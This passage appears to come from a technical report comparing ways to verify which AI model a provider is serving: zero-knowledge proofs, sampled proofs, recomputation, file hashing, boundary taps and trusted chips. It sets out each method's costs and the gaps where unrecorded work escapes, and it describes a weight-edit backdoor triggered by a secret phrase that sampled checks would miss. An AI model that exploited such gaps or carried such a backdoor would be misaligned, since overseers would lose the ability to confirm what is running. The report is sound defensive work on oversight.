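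The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) says it is technically feasible with current methods, and commercially useful, to prove which version of a model is running. With such a proof, an auditor could learn whether the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated. FlashProve supports the report's view for short answers to customers, but much less for the long tasks that AI agents perform.

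### Proving only a sample

A 72-fold overhead matters less if the provider doesn't have to prove every answer. Suppose the provider commits to all its answers as it sends them, for example through hashes at the boundary, and the checker later demands proofs for 460 a day, chosen at random. The provider can't know in advance which answers it will have to prove, so it can't be honest only on those. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 460 requests of 1,024 tokens in an hour and a quarter. If the example model uses all 70 billion of its weights for every token, the work might take about four times as long, or five hours a day on one of the 8,000 accelerators.

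Long contexts weaken this argument. An answer depends on everything the model has read, so the proof has to cover those tokens as well as the new ones. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens in its context and writes 200 more. The host normally reuses its stored results for the first 100,000 and computes only the last 200, but the proof has to cover all 100,200, about 500 times as many. The overhead compared with running the model can therefore rise by several orders of magnitude.

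Even so, the total computation stays manageable if the number of proofs is fixed. Proving 460 such requests a day would occupy about 20 accelerators if the computation per token stayed the same. That is optimistic, because each token in a longer context has to be processed with more earlier tokens. More seriously, FlashProve cannot yet handle such requests at all. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a rival system from the start-up Attestable with a limit of 16,000 tokens, which the company calls temporary. That is still too short for the agent in this example. Recomputation also has to process the whole context, but it can do so at the speed of an ordinary serving program.

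Sampling can also replace the full proof of a single answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider records every step of a computation in a hash tree, and the checker asks to see a few randomly chosen paths through the computation. On Llama-2-7B and a small image-recognition model, this cut the time to produce the evidence from minutes to milliseconds. The evidence is weaker, because a small sample might miss a few falsified steps. Swapping the whole model would change almost every step and should be easy to catch.

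### Comparison with file hashing

| Method | What the operator must trust | What it covers | Cost | Does unrecorded work escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hashing | The reference hash, the checking machine and its route to each host | Stored files at the time of reading | 140 TB of reading for all 1,000 hosts, or 45 GB with sampled blocks | Yes |
| Recomputation | A correctly hashed replay copy, the replay machine and the recorder | The sampled answers, including the effects of adapters and prompts | One to three extra hosts to check 1 per cent of answers | Yes |
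| Boundary taps with replay | The replay copy, the taps and the guards who rule out other exits | All traffic on the tapped links | Storage for all traffic, and a device that nobody has yet built | Yes, if its results stay inside or fit through a small leak |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The commitment and the program that checks proofs | Each proved answer, up to 1,024 tokens | About 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time for each proved answer | Yes |
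| Text alone | A genuine set of answers for comparison | Large differences between models | Hundreds or thousands of test questions | Yes |

Boundary taps do the most to limit unrecorded work, but they must be combined with physical security and measures such as memory wipes. Trusted execution environments can tie an output to a hash of the weights with much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the checker then has to trust the chip.

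File hashing is better than recomputing outputs at finding rare faults. Suppose an adversary edits the weights so that the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. On other prompts, the edited model may give the same answers as the original, apart from differences small enough to pass as rounding errors. A random sample of answers will miss the edit unless one of the sampled prompts contains the phrase, but hashing the whole file will find it. Hashing can also stop a host from loading the wrong file, while recomputation finds the problem only after the model has answered someone.

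An operator that checks both files and outputs can use disagreements between them to narrow down the cause. If a host's file matches the manifest but its answers fail, the likely causes are changed weights in memory, an unapproved adapter or prompt, or a software update that altered the arithmetic. Restarting the host would destroy evidence of the first two, so staff should copy the accelerators' memory first. If the answers pass but the file fails, someone may have saved the same weights in a different format. The file may also have changed after the host loaded the right model, in which case the host will load the wrong one at its next restart. Staff should then replace the file before restarting the host and keep the faulty copy for investigation.
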